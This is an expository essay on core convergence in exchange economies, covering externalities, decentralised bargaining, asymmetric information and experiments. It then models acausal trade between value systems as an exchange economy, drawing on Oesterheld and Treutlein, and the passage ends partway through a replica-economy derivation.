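Suppose that everyone in the continuum version of the apple and nut economy can also burn up to one unit of coal. Burning a unit gives a person a benefit of 1, but everyone suffers a loss of 3 times the average amount burned. A finite group has no effect on this average, so each member does best by burning a full unit. Small groups can still block every split of the apples and nuts except t = 1/2. The f-core therefore has a single outcome, in which apples and nuts trade one for one and everyone burns a full unit of coal. Each person's utility is 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −1.5, compared with 0.5 if nobody burned any.

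The terms of trade are exactly competitive here, but everyone would be better off with less pollution. A finite group that stopped burning coal would lose 1 per member and gain nothing. A coalition containing a share α of the population would lower average coal burning by α, for a net gain of 3α − 1 per member. Stopping would therefore benefit the coalition only if it contained more than a third of the population, assuming everyone else kept burning coal.

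*On f-Core Equivalence with General Widespread Externalities* (Hammond, 1998) extends the theorem to externalities that don't come directly from trading, such as burning coal in this example. Like Aumann's, the proof considers only trades in rational quantities. If some weighted average of such trades is zero, the weights can be rational too, and multiplying them by a common denominator gives a whole number of people for each trade. This produces a finite blocking coalition without Lyapunov's theorem. Without further assumptions, the extension guarantees only a quasi-equilibrium.

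Hammond (1994), in *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*, describes the limited efficiency that remains. For a given level of pollution, no reallocation of private goods can make some people better off without hurting others. Finite groups also can't make their members better off by bargaining among themselves, because they can't change total pollution.

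Hammond argues that taxing each unit of pollution or issuing a limited number of tradable permits, as economists often propose, solves only part of the problem. A market for coal permits would ensure that the people who benefit most from coal are the ones who burn it, but someone still has to decide how many permits to issue. That number is a public good, because the same total affects everybody. Choosing it correctly would require something like Lindahl prices, with each person paying or receiving an amount that reflects how much pollution bothers them. But only they know how much it bothers them, and they would have a reason to misreport it.

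## Would actual bargaining end up in the core?

The core describes outcomes that no group has a reason to upset, but not how traders would reach one. With three traders of each type, two apple owners and three nut owners can block the split t = 0.6. To act on this, they must know what the others own and like, and be free to drop any deal they have already made with the third apple owner. The new deal must also bind them, because the third apple owner would now accept almost anything to get back in. Finally, they must lose almost nothing by organising. Their total utility would rise by only about 0.05, so a loss of 0.01 per member would cancel the gain.

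Koutsougeras and Ziros, in *Non Walrasian Decentralization of the Core*, complain that the prices in core convergence theorems appear "magically". They study a game in which traders offer goods and place bids at trading posts, and each good's price is the total bid for it divided by the total amount offered. In a large enough economy with smooth, convex preferences, every core allocation is approximately an equilibrium of this game after small transfers of income, so no trader could gain much by manipulating the prices. This helps explain why traders would stay at a core outcome, but not how they would reach it.

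### When early trades are final

Suppose an apple owner and a nut owner first swap a tenth of an apple for three tenths of a nut. They then hold (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.7), and both are better off. Next, they trade three tenths of an apple at one nut per apple and end up with (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). Each now values an extra bit of apple as much as an extra bit of nut, so neither wants to trade further. The second trade was at the market price, but the first left the apple owner richer, so the final split is t = 0.6.

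The same can happen in a market of any size. Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods*, model traders who meet in pairs and buy or sell one good at a time for money whenever both gain. They prove that if all goods and traders keep coming into play, everyone eventually agrees on prices and the outcome is Pareto optimal. But the agreed prices are not the competitive prices for the original endowments "unless by accident". In their simulations, traders who started with the same holdings reached different outcomes, depending on who met whom.

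Edgeworth's recontracting avoids this problem because a nut owner who finds a better partner can cancel the first swap. Without recontracting, the nut owner would have to foresee the better offer and refuse the first one.

### Bargaining one meeting at a time

Game theorists have studied markets of traders who look ahead in this way. In a 1985 model by Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, buyers and sellers of a single item meet in pairs and bargain over the price, and a pair that agrees leaves the market. Suppose the item is worth 0 to sellers and 1 to buyers, and newcomers keep the numbers constant, with two buyers for every seller. Let α be a seller's chance of meeting a buyer in each period, and β a buyer's chance of meeting a seller. If each pair splits equally what they gain by agreeing now instead of searching further, then as waiting becomes cheaper the price p approaches the value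 at which

p/(1 − p) = α/β.

Sellers find partners twice as fast, so α/β is 2 and the price approaches 2/3. If everyone present could trade at once, competition among the buyers would push the price to 1. Here a seller meets only one buyer at a time, and a buyer who waits will eventually find a seller.

Economists dispute whether 2/3 is really a non-competitive price. One buyer enters for each seller, so if we count newcomers instead of the people present, supply equals demand at any price between 0 and 1. Andrew McLennan and Hugo Sonnenschein defended a reading of this kind in 1991. Dagan, Serrano and Volij (1996), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Competition*, reject it because the inflow of people never ends, so nothing in the model ensures that total purchases match total supply if traders depart from equilibrium.

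Douglas Gale had avoided the problem in 1986 by assuming that the people who enter add up to a finite total. His traders form a continuum, meet in pairs, can trade many times before leaving, and lose nothing by waiting. Every equilibrium of his model is competitive. Smooth preferences are important to this result. A trader about to leave who valued apples more than others did could gain by staying for one more small trade, so everyone must leave with the same marginal rate of exchange. Gale's proof also needs further restrictions. According to Dagan and colleagues, his version for finitely many types excludes utility functions such as √(xy).

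Dagan and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption and let larger groups meet. In each round, some traders are randomly left alone and the others are placed in groups of various finite sizes. One member proposes a trade for the whole group, and it goes ahead only if all the others accept. Anyone in a group may then leave the market and consume what they hold. In every equilibrium, almost everyone leaves with the best bundle they could afford at competitive prices.

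The proof turns blocking into a profit opportunity. Suppose that apple owners expect a utility of 0.75 from the market and nut owners expect 0.25. A trader who is about to leave could instead wait for a meeting with one apple owner and three nut owners who have not yet traded. As we saw earlier, these four can reach 0.87 and 0.29 by trading among themselves at three nuts per apple. The fifth person could propose this trade, keep a sliver of the goods as a commission, and still make all four better off. Waiting is free, so nobody should leave while such groups might turn up. But traders gain nothing from their goods until they leave, so some must leave eventually, and no such opportunity can exist in equilibrium. The theorem on finite coalitions by Hammond, Kaneko and Wooders then implies that the outcome is competitive. (The apple and nut economy illustrates the argument but does not satisfy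 all the theorem's conditions, which include that traders prefer their endowment to having nothing.)

The number of people who can trade together matters when preferences are not smooth. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, each person has ten dollars and a car of type a, b or c, with equal numbers owning each type. Everyone values their own type at 1, the next type in the cycle a, b, c, a at 1.5, and the remaining type at 0. If the owners of a and b swap, the first gains 0.5 and the second loses 1, so no payment can make the swap worthwhile for both. Three people, one owning each type, could swap in a circle and each gain 0.5. But if only pairs can meet, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades.

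In all these models, traders can't see what a partner did earlier. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1990), in *Decentralized Trading, Strategic Behaviour and the Walrasian Outcome*, show why this matters in a frictionless market where finitely many traders meet in pairs. The competitive outcome is the only equilibrium if behaviour depends only on the time and on who is still present, but there are also non-competitive equilibria if traders can respond to past events and to their partner's identity as well.

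In one example, a seller has an item worth nothing to them, and two buyers each value it at 1. The core price is 1, because at any lower price the seller and the excluded buyer could both do better by trading with each other. But suppose everyone expects buyer 1 to get the item for 0.5.

- If buyer 2 offers 0.9, the seller refuses, because everyone expects the seller to hold out for 1 after such an offer and to get it.
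- If the seller offers the item to buyer 2 for 0.9, buyer 2 refuses, because everyone expects buyer 2 to get it for nothing after such an offer.

Given these expectations, nobody gains by departing from the plan, and similar expectations can support any other price between 0 and 1. A thousand more buyers would make no difference, since the seller would treat their offers the same way. The equilibrium depends on everyone remembering who broke the pattern, whereas the core is defined as if the seller and buyer 2 simply take the better deal.

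### When some traders know more than others

Blocking is harder to define when traders have private information, because it depends on what coalition members tell each other. Robert Wilson proposed two definitions in 1978. In the coarse core, a coalition can act only on what its members already know in common. In the fine core, members can pool everything they know. According to Kamishiro and Serrano's *Equilibrium Blocking in Large Quasilinear Economies* (2009), the coarse core is "too large" to shrink to market outcomes, while the fine core is often too small and may be empty.

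Serrano, Vohra and Volij (2000), in *On the Failure of Core Convergence in Economies with Asymmetric Information*, showed by example that the coarse core need not converge. Kamo (2011), in *Core Convergence with Differential Information*, gives the example's numbers, and the two goods can be thought of as apples and nuts. Each apple owner has 24 apples and each nut owner has 24 nuts. Everyone's utility from x apples and y nuts is the fourth root of xy, so n of each gives √n. It will either rain or stay dry, with equal probability, and the weather affects neither endowments nor tastes. Apple owners know which it will be, but nut owners don't. Contracts can depend on the weather.

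| | Apple owner, rain | Apple owner, dry | Nut owner, rain | Nut owner, dry | Nut owner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market outcome | 12 of each | 12 of each | 12 of each | 12 of each | 3.46 |
| Alternative | 15 of each | 8 of each | 9 of each | 16 of each | 3.50 |

The alternative is in the coarse core however many copies of the traders we add. Neither apple owners nor nut owners can improve on it by themselves, because each group lacks the other's good. A mixed coalition needs a single plan that makes the apple owners better off in both kinds of weather and the nut owners better off on average. In rain, the alternative gives apple owners more than their market share, so the coalition would like to leave some of them out. In dry weather, it gives apple owners less, so the coalition would like to leave out some nut owners, but it has to choose its members before the nut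 owners know the weather.

Suppose the coalition leaves out one apple owner in ten and keeps the rest as well off as before. It now has nine apples for every ten nuts, and does best by giving everyone the two goods in that ratio. In rain, each nut owner gets about 8.8 apples and 9.8 nuts, which is as good as 9.27 of each, compared with 9 before. In dry weather, each gets about 14.8 apples and 16.4 nuts, which is as good as 15.57 of each, compared with 16 before. A nut owner's expected utility falls from 3.5 to 3.495. Leaving out one nut owner in ten instead lowers it to 3.494. No other proportion of the two types raises it above 3.5.

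Serrano and colleagues found the same failure for several other definitions of the core. They attribute it to private information ruling out some coalitions, not to any individual's information being especially important. In this example, every apple owner knows the weather, so none of them has a monopoly on that information.

Kamo restores convergence by changing the definition of market equilibrium. In the usual definition, an apple owner who knows that it will rain can spend only what their endowment is worth in rain. Kamo lets traders move income between rain and dry weather, as if they had made a bet before learning the weather. At suitable prices, an apple owner in the alternative overspends in rain by exactly as much as they underspend in dry weather. Every allocation in the coarse core that survives copying is then an equilibrium in this broader sense. But this example has a whole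 curve of such equilibria. The equation for the surviving outcomes even allows apple owners to get almost 18 of each good in rain if they get almost nothing in dry weather, so the terms of trade are not determined.

Another response is to let members learn from each other's willingness to join. In dry weather, four apple owners and three nut owners could give each apple owner 9.6 apples and 7.2 nuts, and each nut owner 19.2 apples and 14.4 nuts. For an apple owner this is as good as about 8.3 of each good, and for a nut owner about 16.6, compared with 8 and 16 under the alternative. Apple owners would refuse this in rain, when they are due 15, so an apple owner who accepts reveals that it will be dry, and the nut owners can safely join. Kamishiro and Serrano prove that, with objections of this kind, the core shrinks to outcomes that would be competitive if everyone knew the facts, provided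 the same uncertainty affects all copies of the economy, as here. If each copy has its own separate uncertainty, convergence requires more elaborate schemes, which choose coalitions at random and let information pass between them.

Their full equivalence result assumes that one good works like money for everyone. Without this assumption, the core still shrinks, but it may exclude a market outcome because traders could gain by insuring one another.

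### What people do in the laboratory

Edward Chamberlin reported an early market experiment in 1948. He gave each student a card with a buyer's value or a seller's cost, then let them walk around and bargain in pairs. Each trade was final. In 42 of his 46 markets, the students traded more units than they would have in competitive equilibrium, and in 39 the average price was below the competitive price. People often settled with an early partner, so some buyers and sellers who would have been priced out of a competitive market still traded.

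Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out bids and offers to the whole room and anyone can accept one. He repeated each market several times with the same values. In his first test, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, the competitive price was $2.00, and the average price rose from about $1.80 in the first round to about $2.03 in the fifth. Prices in later double auctions were often close to the competitive price with only four buyers and four sellers. The participants knew only their own values, far less than traders would need to know to form a blocking coalition. When sellers instead posted fixed prices that buyers could only accept or reject, prices usually approached the competitive level more slowly and from above.

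Participants in these experiments could not form coalitions and make joint deals, so the experiments test trading rules rather than the core. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth came closer to testing the core in 1977 with a game in which one player could earn 100 points with either of two others, who could earn nothing without that player. As with the seller and two buyers, the core gives the strong player all 100 points. The strong players usually got less, and how much they got depended on what the players could say to each other and what they knew about each other's offers.

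A direct test of Edgeworth's claim would let people swap goods, form groups and cancel provisional deals, then repeat the market with more traders of each type. Such experiments are much rarer than auction experiments, so there is little evidence on whether the range of outcomes from free-form bargaining narrows as he predicted.

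## Can acausal trade be described as an exchange economy?

Acausal traders never meet or hand anything over. Before we can ask whether core convergence applies to them, we have to decide what counts as a trader, a good, an endowment and a price.

### Trading the use of resources

Let each trader be a value system, meaning a set of preferences about the whole world that many separate agents may share. The holders of a value system control some resources in their own universe. A "universe" here is any region that agents elsewhere can neither reach nor signal to, so it could be a distant part of our own space.

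Suppose the holders of value system A want as many A-goods as possible to exist, no matter which universe the goods are in. They start with no A-goods, only resources that they could turn into A-goods or something else. We can treat this productive capacity as what people trade. Capacity in A's universe (A-capacity) and capacity in B's universe (B-capacity) are different goods, because a unit of one may make different things from a unit of the other.

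| In an exchange economy | In acausal trade |
|---|---|
| Trader | A value system whose holders control some resources |
| Good | Capacity in one kind of universe |
| Endowment | The capacity that the holders control in their own universe |
| Final bundle | All the capacity, in any universe, that serves the value system |
| Price | The rate at which one kind of capacity exchanges for another |

If one unit of A-capacity trades for two units of B-capacity, A's holders devote one unit in their own universe to B's values for every two units that B's holders devote to A's values. Nothing moves between the universes. An exchange economy has no production, but we can include production in the traders' preferences. For example, if a unit of B-capacity can make two A-goods, A gets a utility of 2 from it.

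### Two universes that suit each other's values

Suppose A and B each control one unit of capacity. A unit in A's universe can make one A-good or two B-goods, and a unit in B's universe can make one B-good or two A-goods. Without trade, each makes its own goods and gets a utility of 1. If each makes the other's goods instead, both get 2.

Suppose one unit of A-capacity trades for p units of B-capacity. A gets 1 by keeping its unit and 2p by selling it, so A sells everything if p is above 1/2. By the same reasoning, B sells everything if p is below 2. Between these limits, A wants p units of B-capacity and B sells its only unit, so p must be 1. At p = 1/2 or below, B wants at least two units of A-capacity, and at p = 2 or above, A wants at least two units of B-capacity, but only one unit of each exists. The only market-clearing price is therefore one for one, and each trader gets 2.

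Many other efficient splits also leave both better off than no trade. For example, A could keep part of its own capacity while B devotes all of its capacity to A.

| A's utility | B's utility | A-capacity that serves B | B-capacity that serves A | B-capacity per unit of A-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
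| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first and last rows are the limits at which one side gains nothing. With only two traders, the core contains every efficient split between these limits, just as it contained every t from 0 to 1 in the apple and nut economy. We discuss later whether more agents would narrow this range.

Both agents can gain from trade even if one universe is better at making both goods. Suppose a unit in A's universe makes ten A-goods or eight B-goods, while a unit in B's universe makes three A-goods or one B-good. If A devotes a fifth of its unit to B, and B devotes its whole unit to A, A's utility rises from 10 to 11 and B's from 1 to 1.6. Making a B-good means giving up 1.25 A-goods in A's universe but three in B's. A's universe therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in B-goods and should supply them.

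Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents who help one another but still favour their own values would exploit only large comparative advantages. Suppose each side can use a unit of resources to make either 1 unit of goods it values or 1.1 units of goods the other side values. If each side gives its own values 1.2 times the weight of the other's, it prefers to make its own goods, since 1.2 is more than 1.1. Each side then gets 1 unit, when both could have had 1.1 by making goods for each other.

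### Caring about places one will never see

A cannot receive the A-goods made in B's universe, so it gains from them only if it cares that they exist there. Oesterheld lists this among several conditions for cooperation across universes. A participant's values must concern the state of the world, not only its own experiences or conduct. Others must be able to work out what those values are and have some way of serving them. He doubts that everyone cares about what happens far away, because most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give little to charities that help distant people.

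One of his thought experiments involves the Namuhs, an intelligent species that cares only about other Namuhs. Their bodies need different laws of physics, so no Namuh could live in our universe. They do not care about simulated Namuhs either. In the model, a trader like this gets no utility from capacity elsewhere and keeps all its own capacity at any price.

Many value systems might fall between these cases. If A values a distant A-good at a fraction d of a local one, the one-for-one trade gives A a utility of 2d instead of 1, so A gains only if d is more than 1/2.

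Universes can also gain from trade when no two of them can help each other directly. Suppose there are three universes in a circle, like the three car owners who could gain only by all swapping together, and each can use its capacity to make one of its own goods or two of the next universe's. If all three kinds of capacity have the same price, each universe can sell its unit of capacity to the next universe and buy a unit from the previous one, which gives it two of its own goods instead of one. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that such circles allow higher gains from trade.

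### Doubt about the other side

A cannot observe whether B exists. Suppose A thinks B exists with probability q and is sure that B, if it exists, will keep its side of the trade. In the one-for-one trade, A gives up the one A-good it could have made at home and gets an expected 2q A-goods. So A expects to gain only if q is more than 1/2.

If A doubts B's existence more than that, it needs better terms. It gains only if it gets more than 1/(2q) units of B-capacity for each unit of its own, which is 1.25 units when q is 0.4. If B thinks A exists with probability r, B will give less than 2r units in return. A rate that suits both exists only if 1/(2q) is less than 2r, which means qr must be more than 1/4. Two traders who each give the other a 50% chance of existing therefore have nothing to gain from trade, although each could make twice as much for the other as for itself.

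A may also be unsure whether B's choice depends on its own. Oesterheld considers a case where each agent can either take a benefit or cooperate by giving the other a larger one. If B makes the same choice as A 80% of the time, B cooperates with probability 0.8 if A cooperates and 0.2 if A doesn't, a difference of 0.6. Cooperating is then worthwhile for A if the benefit to B is more than 1/0.6, or 5/3, times the benefit A gives up.

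These discounts multiply. If c is the difference between the two probabilities, the one-for-one trade benefits A only if 2 × q × d × c is more than 1. When q, d and c are all 0.8, the product is 1.02, so A barely gains.

### Treutlein's model

Treutlein studies agents who cannot interact but reason in similar ways, so that one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. He calls this evidential cooperation and sees no principled distinction between it and acausal trade, in which agents reach agreement by simulating one another. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ in its own universe. In most of his results, utilities are additively separable, which means that

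uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ),

where uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is the utility that player i gets from what happens in player j's universe. The two-universe example has this form. A's utility is the number of A-goods made at home plus the number made in B's universe.

Some value systems violate the assumption, even though it seems natural when universes cannot affect one another. Someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere can't judge a change in one universe without knowing about the others. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) to exist somewhere. A second would add nothing for this person, so the value of working on the problem depends on what others are doing.

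An exchange economy is more flexible in this respect, because a trader's utility can combine goods in any way, including ways that are not additively separable, such as √(xy). But in an exchange economy each unit of capacity serves only one trader, whereas in Treutlein's model the same action can serve several value systems at once or harm some of them. If A disliked B-goods as much as it liked A-goods, the one-for-one trade would give A two A-goods and two B-goods, for a total of zero. Making one of each without trade would also give zero, so A would have no reason to trade.

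His main example, adapted from one by Armstrong, shows that universes can gain from trade even if they are all equally good at making everything. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets a utility of 1 from every unit that anyone spends on her values. Bob gets √(2x) from x units spent on his values in Alice's universe, and the same from x units spent in his own. If each spends all their resources on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. But Bob would gain much more per unit from the first resources spent on his values in Alice's universe than from the last ones spent in his own.

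Treutlein uses the example to explain the general rule that if the rate of exchange between Alice's utility and Bob's differs between the two universes, both players can gain when one universe spends more on Bob and the other spends less. Here, the rates are equal when both universes spend the same amount, x, on Bob. Alice then gets 15 − 2x and Bob gets 2√(2x), and both do at least as well as without trade when x is between 1.25 and 2.5.

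Market terms can be very different from an even-handed bargain. Alice regards the two kinds of capacity as perfect substitutes, so they must have the same market price, and Bob spends his income of 5 units equally on both. This makes x equal to 2.5, which gives Bob 4.47 but leaves Alice with 10, the same as without trade, so Bob gets the whole gain. Under the Nash bargaining solution (the split that maximises the product of the gains), x is about 1.85 and Alice has 11.3.

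### Beliefs as weights on trade

Treutlein then drops the assumption that players know who else exists. Each player has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about the types of the others. For two types, his condition for a compromise to benefit A can be written as

(n − 1) × [p(B|A) × G − p(A|A) × L] ≥ L,

where n is the number of universes, and p(B|A) and p(A|A) are the probabilities that a holder of A assigns to any other universe being of type B or A. G is how much each B universe does for A under the compromise, and L is how much each A universe gives up.

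In the two-universe example, G is 2 and L is 1. If there is one other universe, which either holds B or is empty, the condition is that 2q is at least 1, as before. If there are very many universes, the single L on the right hardly matters, and the condition becomes that 2p(B|A) is at least p(A|A). If every universe holds either A or B, A gains when it gives B a probability of more than 1/3.

The threshold changes because A's holders everywhere make the same choice, and each gains when A-goods are made anywhere. They therefore care about the total capacity each value system controls. Suppose 60% of the universes hold A and 40% hold B. If everyone makes the other side's goods, A's total rises from 0.6 to 0.8 per universe and B's rises from 0.4 to 1.2. B-capacity is scarcer, so one unit of it exchanges for 1.5 units of A-capacity.

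The two sides may also disagree about these proportions. For example, each might regard its own existence as evidence that its values are common. If holders of A think a quarter of the other universes hold B, and holders of B think a quarter hold A, both expect to lose from the full swap, giving up 0.75 per universe and receiving 0.5.

Treutlein found that this kind of doubt can reduce the gains quickly. In one of his examples, both types have the same resources, and spending x units on a value system produces a utility of √x. The table shows the best symmetric compromise when there are very many universes.

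| Probability that another universe holds the other values | Share of resources each side devotes to the other's values | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain from acausal trade falls roughly with the square of the probability that a partner exists, because each side expects fewer partners and each partner does less for it. Armstrong called this a "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns, where the first few resources spent on a value system matter far more than later ones.

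### Specialisation and competition between sellers

*Universes can specialize*, an internet forum post, argues for taking the market picture seriously, on the grounds that each universe should make whatever it is best suited to make compared with other universes, whoever lives there. If our universe were good for making diamonds, people here would mostly make diamonds, even if nobody here wanted them. They would do this to earn credit with diamond-lovers elsewhere, and use that credit to have their own values served in other universes. Advanced civilisations would find out what others want by simulating them, and would cooperate only with those who cooperate. The argument assumes that the value of resources does not diminish much, at least beyond some low threshold.

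The post also considers the price of such services. Suppose Alice, who lives elsewhere, would value a particular QR code in our universe very highly. Whoever makes it couldn't demand an enormous payment, because other people in our universe could also make it, and competition would drive the price down to the cost of making the code. In the exchange economy, this follows from treating all capacity in our universe as a single good. If the code needs a millionth of a unit, Alice pays the price of a millionth of a unit, however much she wants it.

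The argument requires several independent sellers in the same kind of universe, just as apple owners lose their bargaining power only if nut owners can do without one of them. If one value system controlled all of our universe's capacity, it would be like the single atom that owned all the apples, and the core would include outcomes far better for it than trading at the market price. Alice must also be able to switch to a seller who offers better terms, which is not straightforward when she can only predict what the sellers will do.

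### A market or a shared compromise?

The post itself includes the concern that the market picture may be wrong, because everyone might instead adopt one compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everybody's values, and maximise it wherever they are. Treutlein proves that under additive separability, players who all maximise the same weighted sum, with positive weights on everyone, reach a Pareto optimal outcome. If they use different weights, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, provided the boundary of what each can achieve has no kinks.

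The two descriptions sometimes give the same outcome. In the two-universe example, let the weights on A's and B's utilities be w and v. A's universe should make B-goods if 2v is more than w, and B's universe should make A-goods if 2w is more than v. If each weight is less than twice the other, the compromise function gives the market outcome, (2, 2). If w is more than twice v, both universes make only A-goods and B gets nothing. The post likewise notes that comparative advantage may not matter if everyone maximises an aggregate function, especially if it is roughly linear.

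If w is twice v, every split from (2, 2) to (3, 0) has the same weighted sum, so the weights cannot determine the terms of trade. Oesterheld describes a similar problem with three players who own cakes and can't talk to each other. No weights reliably make all three better off, because each flavour goes entirely to whoever has the highest weighted utility for it, and at least one player gets no cake. If two players tie, the compromise function has the same value whichever of them gets the cake.

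Market prices do determine a division here. At a price of 1.5 vanilla cakes per strawberry cake, player 2 buys both strawberry cakes and the others share the vanilla cakes.

| Player | Owns | Utility from s strawberry and v vanilla cakes | Utility without trade | Utility under one division Oesterheld mentions | Utility at market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | s + 2v | 3 | 5 | 5 |
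| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4s + v | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | s + v | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

A weighted sum can describe the market outcome only if players 1 and 3 are tied, and the sum alone does not determine how to divide the vanilla cakes between them. Their budgets determine the division, since player 1's original cakes are worth 2.5 vanilla cakes and player 3's are worth 1.5.

Oesterheld looked for weights that would give every participant the same expected gain, possibly scaled by the resources each contributes. He thought the well-off would reject equal weights. A millionaire who compromised with a beggar on equal terms would spend half of his fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little back. Market prices also depend on who owns what, but they don't equalise gains, as Alice's zero gain shows.

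Oesterheld also treats agents who cannot help anyone differently from a market. In an exchange economy, a trader whose capacity is useless to everyone else gets nothing from others. Oesterheld argues that we should still help such agents if they reason as we do, because refusing would be evidence that agents we cannot help will refuse to help us.

The post's footnote on this subject raises the further difficulty that agents might honour deals they would have made before learning who they are. A thought experiment by Oesterheld makes the effect easy to calculate. Two agents will share control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, with equal probability. Agent 1 values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and agent 2 the reverse. Each can send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other.

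- If each serves only themselves, their expected utility is 1.5.
- If they wait to see the flavour and then swap favours, each gets 1.2 cakes and their expected utility is 1.8.
- If they agree beforehand to send everything to whoever likes the flavour more, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, and each agent's expected utility is 2.2.

Under the last arrangement, the agent who dislikes the flavour gets nothing and would be better off backing out. An exchange economy can represent the arrangement if the agents trade before they know the flavour, and the goods are "control of the machine if it makes strawberry" and "control of the machine if it makes vanilla". So the concern is partly about when the agents trade. Real agents already know their values and where they live, so to trade as if they didn't, they would have to be updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before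 learning these facts. Updateless agents might, for instance, shift power away from the values that happen to be common in rich universes, and then current endowments would not determine what each value system can buy.

Different value systems may also want some of the same things. Emery Cooper, in remarks the post describes as off the cuff, expected goods that serve many value systems at once to be important, because many value systems concern groups of complex minds. Cooper also thought it plausible that universes with different laws of physics would specialise a great deal. A good that serves several value systems is closer to a public good than a private one, and a model in which each unit of capacity serves one trader leaves out such goods.

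### Objections from readers of the post

One reader objected that division of labour depends on moving goods to where people want them. The post's author replied that the argument applies only to people who care about goods in other universes. Others asked why anyone should believe these universes exist. The author declined to argue the point and said readers could treat the post as conditional on acausal cooperation being feasible. In the model, this second objection amounts to a low q, which is enough to rule out trade when there is only one possible partner.

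Another reader suggested that most minds might converge on similar values, which would leave much less to trade, since everybody would already be trying to make the same things. Oesterheld considers this unlikely, because decision theory is about how to achieve goals, whatever they are. He gives the example of two writers who agree that causal effects are not all that matters in decisions but have very different values.

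A reader who set out the trade as a formal problem raised the most fundamental objection, that nothing we do here can change what the other universes make, so A only loses the A-goods it could have had by making B-goods instead. This is correct under the standard assumptions of game theory. Treutlein proves that when utilities are additively separable and depend only on players' types, everyone serves their own values at home in every Nash equilibrium (in which each player does as well as possible given what the others do).

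In reply, the author compares the trade to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already decided how to reward you based on what it expects you to choose. If others can predict your decision procedure, settling what it does also settles what they predict and how they respond. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, and describing the situation as an exchange economy does not resolve the disagreement.

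Treutlein makes the idea precise with dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. In a dependency equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given what each of their own actions would indicate about the others' actions. Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that any outcome at least as good for every player as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the two-universe example, these outcomes include every efficient split from (2.5, 1) to (1, 2.5), so an agent who accepts this reasoning has a reason to trade but still doesn't know on what terms.

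## Does a larger population shrink the core when many agents share the same values?

If acausal trade is possible, there may be an enormous number of traders. In ordinary markets, large numbers of traders narrow the range of possible terms. Among agents who can't interact, this effect depends on whether the additional agents have values that the others lack. Two extensions of the two-universe example show why. Both are original derivations, not results from the literature on acausal trade.

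In that example, each side can make twice as many goods for the other as for itself, and the one-for-one swap gives both sides 2. If A instead keeps a share y of its capacity for itself, A gets 2 + y and B gets 2 − 2y. B can get 1 alone, so it refuses any y above 1/2. With one agent on each side, the core contains every y from 0 to 1/2, along with the mirror-image splits that favour B.

### Every agent has different values

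Suppose there are r universes of each kind, A and B, with one agent in each. Each agent wants only its own kind of good, which no other agent wants. A unit of capacity makes one good for any agent on its own side or two for any agent on the other side. Capacity is rival, meaning that a unit used for one agent cannot also serve another.

This is an ordinary replica economy in which people trade A-capacity for B-capacity. Take r = 2 and y = 0.4, so each A-agent gets 2.4 goods and each B-agent gets 1.2. One A-agent and both B-agents can do better without the other A-agent. The A-agent devotes its whole unit to the B-agents, giving them two goods. The B-agents devote 1.25 of their two units to the A-agent, giving it 2.5 goods, and use the remaining 0.75 for themselves. They then have 2.75 goods between them, or 1.375 each.

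For any r, the best coalition against such splits contains r − 1 A-agents and all r B-agents.

1. To leave its A-agents as well off as before, the coalition must make (r − 1)(2 + y) goods for them, which takes (r − 1)(1 + y/2) units of B-capacity.
2. The B-agents get 2(r − 1) goods from the A-agents' capacity and one good from each remaining unit of their own. Their total is 2(r − 1) + r − (r − 1)(1 + y/2), which simplifies to 2r − 1 − (r − 1)y/2.
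3. Under the original split, they have r(2 − 2y). The new total is larger when y(3r + 1)/2 > 1, or

y > 2/(3r + 1).

The coalition can then share the surplus so that every member gains. (If y is large, the B-agents don't have enough capacity for step 1. The A-agents can make the rest at home, and the coalition still blocks.)

| Value systems on each side (r) | Largest y in the core | A-agent's utility | B-agent's utility | Units of B-capacity per unit of A-capacity |
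|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 2.286 | 1.429 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 2.065 | 1.871 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 2.007 | 1.987 | 1.007 |

The splits that favour the B-agents drop out of the core in the same way, so only the one-for-one swap stays in the core of every replica. This result assumes that the B-agents can replace one A-agent's capacity with another's. If each universe could serve only one partner's values, the market would be thin, and each pair could settle on any y up to 1/2.

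### Every agent on a side has the same values

Now suppose that all r A-agents share one value system and all r B-agents share another. Every A-agent wants as many A-goods as possible to exist, no matter which universe the goods are in or who arranged for them. We can divide the totals by r, so that each side's utility is still 2 + y or 2 − 2y.

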